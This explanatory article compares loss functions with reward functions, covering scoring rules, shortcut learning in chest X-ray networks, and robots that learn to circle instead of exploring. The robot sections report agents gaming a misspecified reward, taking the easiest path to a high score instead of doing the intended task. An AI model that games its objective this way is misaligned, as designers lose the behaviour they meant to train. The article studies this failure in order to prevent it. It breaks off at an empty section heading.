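# Why reward functions are harder to design than loss functions

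## What a loss function and a reward function are

In machine learning, a loss function scores a model's output against a known right answer, and a reward function scores what an agent does as it acts in an environment. Training minimizes a loss or maximizes a reward. Mathematically, the two differ by little more than a minus sign, and Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that control theorists describe the same decision problems with costs in place of rewards. People who write these functions report a much larger difference. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, counts the choice of a reward among the hardest parts of applying reinforcement learning to real problems, while designers of image classifiers seldom spend long on their loss.

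### Supervised learning

Supervised learning starts from a fixed collection of examples. Each example pairs an input x, such as a photograph, with a label y, the right answer for that input, such as the word "cat". The model is usually a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable weights that turns an input into an output f(x). Training changes the weights until the outputs come close to the labels. For this the designer needs one number that expresses how far off the network is, and the loss function supplies it. With n examples, the quantity to minimise is the average

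L = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

where ℓ is the loss on a single example. Both the network and the loss are differentiable, so an algorithm called backpropagation can work out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower L. The training program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. The dataset stays the same throughout. Nothing that the network outputs affects which photograph comes next or what its label is.

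Two choices of ℓ cover a large share of practice. When the label is a number, the usual choice is the squared error:

ℓ = (y − f(x))²

If the true temperature tomorrow is 20 degrees and the network predicts 17, the loss is 3² = 9. A prediction of 14 misses by twice as much and has a loss of 36.

When the label is a category, the network outputs a probability for each category, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy:

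ℓ = −ln p(y|x)

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the network assigns to the correct category. If the network assigns 0.8 to "cat" for a photograph of a cat, the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. If it assigns only 0.1, the loss is about 2.30, and if it assigns 1, the loss is zero.

Roy derives both formulas from one principle, maximum likelihood, which selects the weights that make the labels in the dataset most probable. If the examples are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the individual labels' probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign gives the cross-entropy. If the labels are numerical and follow a bell curve of fixed width centred on the network's prediction, the same steps give the squared error, because the logarithm of a bell curve is, up to constants, minus the squared distance from its centre.

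### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent chooses actions that affect an environment, and it learns from rewards instead of labels. At each step t, the environment is in some state sₜ, the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward rₜ. The reward function, R(s, a), determines this number from the state and action. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

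The scheme is very general, and Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give several examples. In a grid with a goal cell, the state is the agent's cell, the actions are moves in the four compass directions, and the reward is −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal. In a board game, the state is the position on the board, an action is a legal move, and the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. A robot arm receives its joint positions, joint velocities and a camera image, and its action is an acceleration for each joint.

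What the agent is trained to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted:

G₀ = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a robot is three moves away from its charging dock. The first two moves earn −1 each, for the energy they use. The third reaches the dock, earns +10 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the return works out as follows.

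| Step | Reward | Discount weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| 2 | +10 | 0.81 | +8.1 |
| Return | | | 6.2 |

According to Murphy, the discount factor γ has two purposes. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when an interaction can go on forever, and it favours agents that finish sooner: with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. A rule of thumb in Roy puts the agent's effective horizon at about 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

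The discount factor γ can change which behaviour is best. Suppose the robot can also stand still for ever at a reward of 0. With γ = 0.9, driving to the dock returns 6.2, so driving is better. With γ = 0.3, the same drive returns −1 − 0.3 + 0.9 = −0.4, so the best policy is to stand still. To specify the task, the designer must therefore fix both the reward function and the discount factor.

Either the environment or the policy may be random, so training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the episodes the policy could produce. Because those episodes depend on the policy, the data change as the agent learns. For example, an agent that turns left at the first junction collects experience of whatever lies to the left.

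The agent gets a score for the action it took but is never told the right action. Roy sees this as the main attraction of reinforcement learning. A designer must be able to rate solutions but doesn't need to know one, so human skill doesn't limit how good the result can be. His example is the board game Go, at which a program surpassed the best human players in 2016. Where good demonstrations already exist, an engineer can skip the reward and train a policy by supervised learning, using the demonstrator's action in each state as the label.

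### The reward hypothesis

All of this assumes that a sum of numbers can represent what a designer wants. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, stated this assumption as the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected cumulative sum of a single received number. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes the hypothesis as a backdrop assumption of the field. Murphy points out that whether it is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes.

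A reward function can trivially express a goal if the goal is one particular behaviour. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a reward of +1 for the desired action and −1 for any other is always enough. But such a reward is equivalent to a label, and only someone who already knows the right action in every state can write it.

A more demanding reading treats a goal as a ranking of everything that might happen. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, take this line and ask what the ranking must look like for the hypothesis to hold. The items they rank are histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and lotteries over histories. Four of their conditions come from the classical utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

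- The ranking covers every pair of options, even if only to declare a tie.
- It contains no cycles.
- A preference for A over B survives when one mixes both with the same chance of some third outcome C.
- For any outcome ranked between a better and a worse one, some lottery over the better and the worse is exactly as good.

These four conditions guarantee a score for whole histories. One could then define the reward at each step as the change in that score, but computing it might require a memory of everything that has happened so far. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition so that the reward depends only on the latest step. Under this condition, putting the same extra step in front of two histories must scale the strength of preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. This factor is the discount. A suitable reward function exists if and only if all five conditions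 hold.

Some human goals do not meet these conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points to values that people cannot compare, or cannot measure on a common scale, and Abel and colleagues prove that no step-by-step reward exists for some tasks. Even when one exists, the designer still has to find it. Bowling and colleagues have an algorithm that constructs the reward from the ranking, but it needs the complete ranking as input, and a designer who wants a car to drive well does not have one.

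### Losses inside reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning programs also contain loss functions, which can blur the distinction between loss and reward. The program minimizes these losses as a way to earn more reward, but the reward defines the task.

One common kind measures prediction error. Many algorithms train a network to forecast the return from each state, using the fact that the return from one step equals the reward at that step plus γ times the return from the next. In the robot's episode, the return from the second move onward is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and the return from the first move onward is −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. Suppose the network currently forecasts 5 for the first state and 8 for the second. The algorithm uses the second forecast to calculate a target for the first, −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. The error is 1.2 and the squared error is 1.44, so the algorithm adjusts the weights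 to move the first forecast from 5 towards 6.2. DQN, the algorithm that learned Atari games from raw screen images, trains its network on this type of error.

The calculation looks like supervised learning with squared error, except that the "label" of 6.2 comes from the reward and the network's own forecast for the next state. If the designer changes the reward at the dock from +10 to −10, the loss formula stays the same, but the agent learns to avoid the dock. A low prediction loss is evidence that the network forecasts return accurately, but not that the return measures anything the designer cares about.

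Policy-gradient methods do without forecasts in their simplest form and adjust the policy directly. With θ for the policy's weights, J for the expected return, E for an average over episodes and Gₜ for the return from step t onward, the direction in which to move the weights is

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Gₜ × ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

Actions followed by high return become more likely. The REINFORCE algorithm runs an episode, adds up the rewards, and shifts the probability of each action taken in proportion to the return that followed. Most versions first subtract a baseline from the return, typically a forecast of the return from the state in which the action was taken. If the forecast is 5, a return of 6.2 makes the action more likely and a return of 3 makes it less likely.

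Standard software minimises, so programmers give it the negative, −Gₜ × ln π(aₜ|sₜ), which they call a surrogate loss. Apart from the factor Gₜ, this is the cross-entropy from the photograph example, with the action the agent took in place of the label. That action is not known to be correct, so only the return determines whether, and how strongly, the update favours it.

### What the designer wants, measures and trains on

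People often use "the objective" to mean any of three things. The intended objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The success measure is whatever people use to judge the finished system. The training signal is the number the algorithm optimises.

Even in supervised learning, the designer's goal, the evaluation metric and the training loss are different things. Someone building a photo classifier wants it to sort users' future pictures usefully, judges it by the share of correct answers on pictures not used in training, and trains it on cross-entropy. With two categories, a network that gives the right one a probability of 0.51 and a network that gives it 0.99 both count as correct, but their losses are about 0.67 and 0.01.

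In reinforcement learning, the gap between intention and signal needs more care because the designer has to invent the signal. Abel and colleagues describe a designer, Alice, and an agent, Bob, and ask separately what task Alice has in mind and what signal would convey it to Bob. Knox compares a person's ranking of the possible outcomes of an episode with the ranking given by their returns. With a perfectly aligned reward function, the two rankings match, including for uncertain prospects. In his example, a vehicle can succeed, stay idle or crash, with returns of 10, 0 and −50, which is the right order. But a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which beats staying idle, and the person in the example would rather the vehicle stayed idle. The crash penalty would have to exceed 90 to reverse that choice, and 990 to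 rule out a gamble with a 1% chance of a crash. The penalty therefore determines how many successes offset one crash, and a designer can easily choose that number without noticing.

A proxy reward is a written or learned reward that stands in for the intended objective. Sometimes the two match exactly. If the designer of the grid wants the agent to reach the goal in the shortest average time, a reward of −1 per step, with no discounting, makes the return equal to minus the time taken, so the intention, the measure and the signal all agree. Often the reward is also meant to help the agent learn. Abel and colleagues distinguish defining the task from this second role, which they describe as laying a trail of "bread crumbs". The second role matters most when the reward is sparse, meaning that it comes only at rare events such as success or a collision.

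Knox observes that in practice, most reinforcement learning problems have a single reward function that serves both purposes. He recommends writing an aligned reward first and keeping any hints in a separate function. The designer can then plot the two returns side by side during training and see whether an agent that collects more hints is also getting better at the task.

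## Why one standard loss serves many supervised tasks

A network that finds tumours in tissue images and a network that translates English into French can both be trained with the same loss, the cross-entropy −ln p(y|x), where x is the input and y is the label. For the tumour network, y is a pathologist's diagnosis. For the translator, y is the next word of a human translation. The formula contains nothing about cells or grammar. The labels define the task, and the loss only determines how heavily each error counts. If a designer wants the tumour network to tell benign tumours from malignant ones, instead of tumours from healthy tissue, they need new labels but can keep the same loss.

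Engineers use the same loss formula for many different tasks. *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025), a review, lists object recognition and ranking among its uses, and *TokenPB* (2026) applies it to a model that checks a robot's actions. The formula needs no redesign from task to task, though good labels can be expensive, and one may object that supervised learning only moves the difficulty into them.

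### The prediction with the lowest loss

An input often leaves the label open. Suppose that among patients whose scans look like a given one, a biopsy finds a tumour in 80% and none in the other 20%. If the network gives a tumour the probability q, its expected cross-entropy is

−0.8 × ln q − 0.2 × ln(1 − q)

The table compares this with two other ways of scoring the same predictions. The absolute error is the distance between q and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a tumour and 0 for no tumour. The last column shows the share of wrong decisions if the hospital treats every q above 0.5 as a tumour.

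| Predicted probability q | Expected cross-entropy | Expected absolute error | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 20% |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 20% |

Expected cross-entropy is lowest at the true probability, q = 0.8, the only point where its slope, −0.8/q + 0.2/(1 − q), is zero. Statisticians call cross-entropy a strictly proper scoring rule because only the true probabilities give the best expected score. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) works through a case with three classes whose true probabilities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and the expected loss is again lowest at those values. Gibbs' inequality proves the same for any number of classes, even though the loss on any single example depends only on the probability given to the correct class.

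The other two columns lack this property. Absolute error keeps falling as q approaches 1, so a network that minimised it would predict a tumour with certainty. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) explains that, in general, predicting the median of the possible answers minimises absolute error and predicting their mean minimises squared error. When 80% of the outcomes are 1 and the rest are 0, the median is 1 and the mean is 0.8, so squared error would also have been sound here. The share of wrong decisions is the same for every q above 0.5, so *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes it as proper but not strictly proper.

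Cross-entropy punishes overconfidence severely. If the network gives the true class a probability of zero even once, its loss is infinite.

The value of 0.50 in the table is also a floor. No network can get below it without information that the scan does not contain. According to *On loss functions and regret bounds for multi-category classification* (2020), the lowest expected cross-entropy equals the entropy of the labels, a measure of how uncertain they remain once one has seen the input:

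H = −Σ p × ln p

Any loss above H is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. For q = 0.9 the excess is about 0.04. When the input fully determines the label, as with clear photographs of cats and dogs, H is zero, so the designer knows the lowest possible loss before training starts. When labels are ambiguous, the designer has to estimate H, for example from how often experts disagree about the same scan.

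### Training on one loss and judging by another

Many users, like the builder of the photo classifier, judge a network by its share of correct answers, but training directly on the error rate is computationally hard, as Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) note in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*. A slight change to one weight usually changes no decision, so the error rate stays flat and backpropagation can't determine which way to adjust the weight. When a decision does flip, the error rate jumps. Cross-entropy changes smoothly with every weight, so practitioners minimise it as a surrogate loss, a formula that stands in for the measure they care about.

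A surrogate loss resembles a proxy reward, but here a theorem connects the stand-in to the real thing. Take the best achievable error rate and the best achievable cross-entropy, and call the distance from each of them the excess. Mao and colleagues prove that

excess error rate ≤ √(2 × excess cross-entropy)

As the excess cross-entropy goes to zero, so does the excess error rate. Suppose every patient had that scan and the network gave a tumour a probability of 0.49. Its excess cross-entropy would be 0.205, so the bound would allow an excess error rate of up to 0.64. The actual excess would be 0.60, because the hospital would decide "no tumour" and be wrong 80% of the time instead of 20%. If the network gave a probability of 0.9 instead, the bound would allow an excess of 0.30, but the actual excess would be zero. A moderately low cross-entropy therefore doesn't guarantee a low error rate,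 though the actual error rate may be much lower than the bound allows.

This simple form of the bound requires a family of networks flexible enough to include the best possible predictor. Otherwise the bound has extra terms, and the network with the lowest cross-entropy in the family may not make the fewest errors. For some goals, the usual surrogates have no such guarantee. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) studies the adversarial loss, which counts an answer as wrong if a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the input could make it wrong. It finds that the surrogates commonly used for this loss have no useful guarantee of this type. Mao and colleagues designed new surrogates that have one.

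Every term in the bound is an average over one distribution of inputs and labels. Unlike an agent's experience, that distribution does not depend on the network's outputs, so researchers can test two classifiers on the same data. The guarantee holds only for that distribution, so it does not apply at a hospital whose patients differ from those in the data.

### Blurred pictures and smooth weather

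Squared error works poorly when a question has several good answers. Suppose a network must predict the next frame of a video, and a certain pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). Guessing black or white gives an expected squared error of 0.5, while guessing grey (0.5) gives 0.25, so the network learns to predict grey, a value that never occurs. *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error* (Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun, 2015) explained the blurred output of video predictors this way, and got sharper frames by adding other terms to the loss, one of which compared the differences between neighbouring pixels. A network that outputs a probability for each brightness level, instead of a single value, can assign half the probability to black and half to white.

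Weather forecasting had the same problem ten years later. GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts global weather up to ten days ahead, was trained on squared error, and it predicts storms that are too weak and smooth. Meteorologists call the cause the double penalty. Squared error penalizes a forecast twice for putting a realistic storm in slightly the wrong place, once where the real storm is missing from the forecast and again where the forecast puts it instead, but it penalizes a forecast with no storm only once.

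Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, put this into a formula. Let the weather variable have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the forecast have a standard deviation σ and a correlation ρ with the truth. The expected squared error is

σ² + 1 − 2σρ

which is lowest at σ = ρ. If the weather is only partly predictable and ρ = 0.6, a forecast with realistic variation (σ = 1) has an error of 0.80. Damping the variation to σ = 0.6 reduces the error to 0.64. The training program finds this improvement without any instruction to smooth.

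To address this, they used a different loss. It splits each weather map into waves of different lengths and scores, for each length, whether the predicted waves have the right strength and line up with the real ones. Under ordinary squared error, predicting weaker waves can reduce the penalty for misalignment. The new loss multiplies the misalignment by the strength of the real or predicted waves, whichever is greater, so predicting weaker waves no longer helps. After about 26 GPU-days of further training on this loss, GraphCast resolved details as small as 160 km, down from 1,250 km, and better predicted tropical cyclone strength and extreme surface winds.

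The formula was misspecified, because the designers wanted realistic weather and it favoured something else. But they could derive the fault in a few lines of algebra and see it by comparing forecasts with recorded weather.

### Rare classes

An average over examples gives little weight to rare cases. In a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), only 1.2% are labeled "pneumonia". A program that always answers "no pneumonia" is right 98.8% of the time. One that outputs a probability of 0.012 whatever the image has a cross-entropy of about 0.065, compared with 0.69 for always outputting 0.5. Even a network that has learned something useful may never flag a patient. If it detects a sign that makes pneumonia twenty times as likely, the probability rises only to 24%, still below the usual cut-off of 50%.

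A common repair multiplies the loss on the rare class by a weight. With a weight of 82, the 1.2% of positive images count for about as much in total as the negative ones. The repair has a cost, because the best output for a true probability p becomes

82p / (82p + 1 − p)

so a patient with a 1.2% chance of pneumonia now gets a score of about 0.5. Anyone who reads the score as a probability must convert it back.

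Alternatively, the designer can keep the loss and change the cut-off. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* says that the cut-off θ should be chosen so that θ/(1 − θ) equals the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed case. If missing a case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should flag every patient whose predicted risk is above 5%. The designer still makes a value judgement, but does so openly and can revise it without retraining the network.

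Changing the cut-off can't make up for a lack of examples. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained simple classifiers on top of MedCLIP, a network that had learned from medical images and text. For collapsed lung, they had 248 positive images out of 69,122 in a Spanish collection. The classifier ranked patients well, but its probabilities were less accurate than those for the other two tasks they tried.

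### Shortcut learning

A network can also reach a low loss through a cue that merely accompanies the label in the data. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied it in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana, and trained standard image networks on cross-entropy. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

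A network trained on the NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The 0.931 was suspicious even without the Indiana result, because the same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Pneumonia labels were far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2%) than at the NIH (1.2%), so a rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital scored 0.861 on the combined test. A network could easily learn the hospital from the image. The researchers trained one to do this, and it correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from both hospitals, partly from the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image.

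To check that the hospital was the cause, they built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. All five had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the share of pneumonia cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
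| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that collection contained only 39 cases of pneumonia. Mount Sinai's labels were also broader, counting cases in which the radiologist had raised pneumonia only as a possibility. But neither problem explains the pattern across the five training sets.

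The loss had worked as intended. In the pooled data, an image with a Mount Sinai token was more likely to show pneumonia, and cross-entropy is lowest when the network uses everything in the image that bears on the label. Any other proper scoring rule would also have rewarded using the token along with signs of infection in the lung. Balancing the data so that both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate did help.

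### Shortcuts in current models

Larger models and larger datasets have not removed the problem. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten large networks that were trained on tissue images and that other researchers build on to recognise cancers. The networks tended to represent images from the same medical centre as more similar than images of the same tissue, and their mistakes about cancer type were often attributable to images of another class from the same centre. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that being able to identify the medical centre from a network's representation does not prove that the network's predictions depend on it. A better test is to change the suspected cue, keep the medical content the same and check whether the prediction changes.

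In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this sort with a cue that people can't see. They took ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and assigned each class, such as a breed of dog, one of 22 JPEG compression settings. Then they trained networks on versions of ImageNet in which a growing share of each class's photographs were compressed at its assigned setting. As the share rose, accuracy fell on the original test photographs and rose on test photographs with the same link between class and compression. These artificial links were much stronger than the natural ones in ImageNet, which are weak. Still, networks trained on a larger version of ImageNet, where the natural link is somewhat stronger, were more sensitive to compression. Blurring the training images, altering their colours and turning some grey reduced the sensitivity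 considerably.

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to add one disease to chest X-rays of patients with no findings, then ran existing diagnostic networks on the images before and after the edit. All the networks changed their predictions for diseases that had not been added. Ark+, the least affected, still raised its scores for every other finding when a lung mass was added. Some of these changes may be justified, because the generator also enlarged the heart in 35–50% of the images for most diseases. Training on real and edited images together improved the AUC in most comparisons, but it overcorrected, so the new network tended to underestimate one disease when another was present.

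The evidence on chest drains is harder to interpret. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. In their own test of MedCLIP, the gap was smaller, at 0.840 versus 0.812. This may not be real progress, because three of the five images they inspected by eye contained a drain despite being labeled "no drain". *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found similar cues, pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, in a general-purpose model that sorted normal from abnormal X-rays.

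Outside medicine, *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about pictures. An umbrella on a sunny day, for instance, can mislead a model into answering that it is raining. On 124 real pictures with a misleading cue, the models scored between 15% and 38%, below the 41% expected from guessing. They scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions. The low scores partly reflect the choice of pictures, which started from questions that one of the models, GPT-4o, had answered wrongly. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier. Further training on examples with misleading cues raised one model's score to 78% on cues it had not seen before, but made it somewhat worse on ordinary questions.

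### How the failures come to light

Choosing a loss can therefore take real work. *Loss Functions in Deep Learning* (Elharrouss, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) reviews many specialised losses and calls for more adaptive ones. But people could find all the failures in this section by running a finished network on labelled data and counting errors. They found the smooth storms using recorded weather, and the dependence on hospitals using 3,807 X-rays from Indiana.

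The labelled data have to resemble the conditions of use, and data from a new hospital do not always meet that requirement. Zech and colleagues point out that a network that detects chest drains instead of collapsed lungs might do well at every hospital, because doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains. It would fail in an emergency department, where patients arrive without drains. To find that error before the network is used on patients, the designer needs labelled X-rays of untreated patients.

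## Robots that drive in circles to avoid obstacles

Robot builders often use a reward to train robots to drive around a room without hitting anything, because the task is easy to describe but nobody has a list of the right steering angle for every view of every room. One hobbyist trained a small wheeled robot this way in an apartment. The robot drove at a fixed speed of about 40 cm per second, and a neural network chose the steering angle ten times a second from a camera image and the robot's recent actions. An accelerometer detected collisions. The robot received a penalty for each collision, then backed up, turned around and carried on. It received no reward or penalty for driving. The hobbyist expected that training the robot to maximise this return would teach it to avoid obstacles.

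The first thing it learned was to drive in tight circles. With enough free floor, it could do so for ever.

### A penalty for collisions and nothing else

Let cₜ be 1 if the robot hits something at step t and 0 otherwise. If each collision costs 1, the return is

G₀ = −(c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …)

When the reward only penalizes collisions, the highest possible total is zero, and every policy that never hits anything reaches it. A robot that drives in circles on the rug therefore scores as well as one that covers the whole apartment without a collision.

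Circling and touring the apartment earn the same return, so the reward doesn't determine which one training will find, but circling is much easier to learn. The network only has to output the same steering angle whatever the camera shows, whereas touring requires it to recognise walls and chair legs. Touring also scores worse than circling until the robot avoids every collision, so a robot that has learned to circle lowers its return by venturing out before then. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a half-trained robot has a 1% chance of a collision at each step. Its expected return is −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1, compared with 0 for the circle. Reducing the chance to 0.1% raises the return to −0.1, which is still worse.

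Raising the collision penalty doesn't help. If the penalty is 10, a half-trained robot that explores and hits something gets −10, while a robot that circles still gets 0. Changing the discount factor doesn't help either, because the circling robot's total reward is zero at any discount. Parking would have been even simpler and also scored zero, but the robot couldn't stop because its speed was fixed.

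The hobbyist added a small penalty that kept growing unless the robot drove straight. Suppose it grows by 0.001 with each step of turning and resets to zero after a straight stretch. A turn of ten steps, enough to get around a chair, adds a penalty of 0.001 + 0.002 + … + 0.010 = 0.055. Ten such turns add 0.55, but a hundred steps of unbroken circling add 5.05, so the penalty discourages circling much more than dodging obstacles. After the change, the robot stopped circling, steered smoothly, drove straight for longer stretches and got around some of the obstacles in the apartment. The penalty could not fix the network's perception, so the robot still failed to avoid obstacles it had not met before and drove worse when the daylight changed.

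Other designers add such a term in advance. In *Broad-persistent Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022), a simulated robot loses 0.1 points for every turning action, explicitly to stop it from running in circles. It also loses 100 for a collision and gains 1,000 for reaching a target. The turning penalty is weak by itself. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, circling forever adds up to a penalty of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. A robot that has not yet found the target therefore does better to circle than to drive straight into a wall, unless the wall is at least 230 steps away. The 1,000-point reward for reaching the target makes circling a bad choice.

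### A reward for distance covered

A designer can also pay the robot for moving. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Monocular Vision based Obstacle Avoidance through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave their robot this reward at each step:

r = v × cos(ω) × δt

Here v is the forward speed, ω is the turning rate and δt is the length of a step, 0.2 seconds. The reward for each step is the distance covered, v × δt, reduced by the cosine when the robot turns. A collision carries a penalty of 10 and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 500 steps, or 100 seconds. The robot can drive at 0.2 or 0.4 metres per second and has five turning rates, ranging from π/6 radians (30 degrees) per second left to π/6 radians per second right. Xie and colleagues wanted to make the robot drive as fast as possible and to penalise it for rotating on the spot.

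A robot that rotates on the spot has v = 0 and receives no reward, as intended. The actual robot had a minimum speed of 0.2 metres per second, so it could not have rotated on the spot anyway. But a robot that moves forward while turning drives in a circle of radius v/ω and receives a good deal of reward.

| Behaviour | Reward per step | Total for the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Straight at 0.4 m/s, no collision | 0.080 | 40.0 |
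| Circle of radius 1.53 m at 0.4 m/s | 0.077 | 38.6 |
| Circle of radius 0.76 m at 0.4 m/s | 0.069 | 34.6 |
| Circle of radius 0.38 m at 0.2 m/s | 0.035 | 17.3 |
| Straight at 0.4 m/s, collision at step 100 | 0.080, then −10 | −2.0 |

The straight run in the first row requires 40 metres of clear floor, which few rooms have. The tightest circle at full speed needs a clear space about 1.5 metres across, plus the width of the robot, and earns 87% as much reward without using the camera. No run that ends in a collision can match it, since even a robot that drives straight and crashes on the last step gets only 40 − 10 = 30. These totals leave out discounting. With γ = 0.99, a straight run that ends in a collision earns as much as the tight circle if it lasts about 276 steps, but that still requires 22 metres of clear floor.

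Xie and colleagues trained the network in simulation and then ran it on a real robot in a room with boxes, chairs and a bin. The robot avoided the obstacles, even after the researchers rearranged them, but it usually followed much the same path. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which is higher for driving straight than for turning. The robot therefore drove a loop with the smallest curvature available, which let it keep its top speed. This is much better than driving in tight circles, and it is about the best result the reward formula could produce, because a robot that never stops in a closed room has to turn eventually.

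The same reward formula can have a very different effect on a robot with different actions. *Danger-aware Adaptive Composition of DRL Agents for Self-navigation* (2018) uses this reward, minus a constant time penalty, for a robot that can drive at up to 0.4 metres per second when going straight, 0.2 in a gentle turn, and 0.1 in a sharp turn. Leaving the constant aside, 500 steps of straight driving still earn 40, but the gentle circle earns 19.6 and the sharp one 9.6. The sharpest circle is now worth 24% of straight driving instead of 87%, because the available actions limit the robot's speed in turns.

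### What a penalty on turning costs

A robot has to turn to avoid obstacles, so a penalty on turning conflicts with the task. Quiñones-Ramírez, Ríos-Martínez and Uc-Cetina (2023), in *Robot path planning using deep reinforcement learning*, measured this conflict on a simulated robot with a depth camera. They compared a simple reward based only on collisions with one that also favoured high speed and little turning. In the main test, the robot started close to an obstacle and had 100 steps. Because an agent with only a collision penalty might move in circles, they added a second test on a walled circuit with no room to circle.

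| Reward | Camera image | Collisions near obstacles | Collisions on the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Small | 43% | 73% |
| Simple | Large | 42% | 48% |
| With speed and turning terms | Small | 75% | 82% |
| With speed and turning terms | Large | 71% | 58% |

The agents with the extra terms drove at full speed and barely turned, which explains why they collided so often. They also needed more training to learn to avoid collisions, so longer training might have narrowed the gap. The agents with the simple reward used all the actions about equally often, with a slight preference for dodging to one side. This pattern doesn't suggest that they were stuck driving in circles, so a collision penalty alone allows circling but doesn't always cause it.

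Current designs still include a term against turning, along with many others. Golemo, Moniz and colleagues (2026), in *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog*, trained a four-legged robot to lead a blind person along a path, using a reward with 14 terms. Eight penalise the robot or the person for hitting a wall, an obstacle or a pedestrian, or for leaving the path. One rewards a moderate forward speed, two discourage sideways movement and turning, one penalises sudden motion, and two keep a safety zone clear around the robot and around the person. The designers had to choose a weight for every term. They also programmed the simulator to move the robot forward by default and added a separate safety filter that checks the network's commands before the robot carries them out.

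### An evolved robot in a corridor

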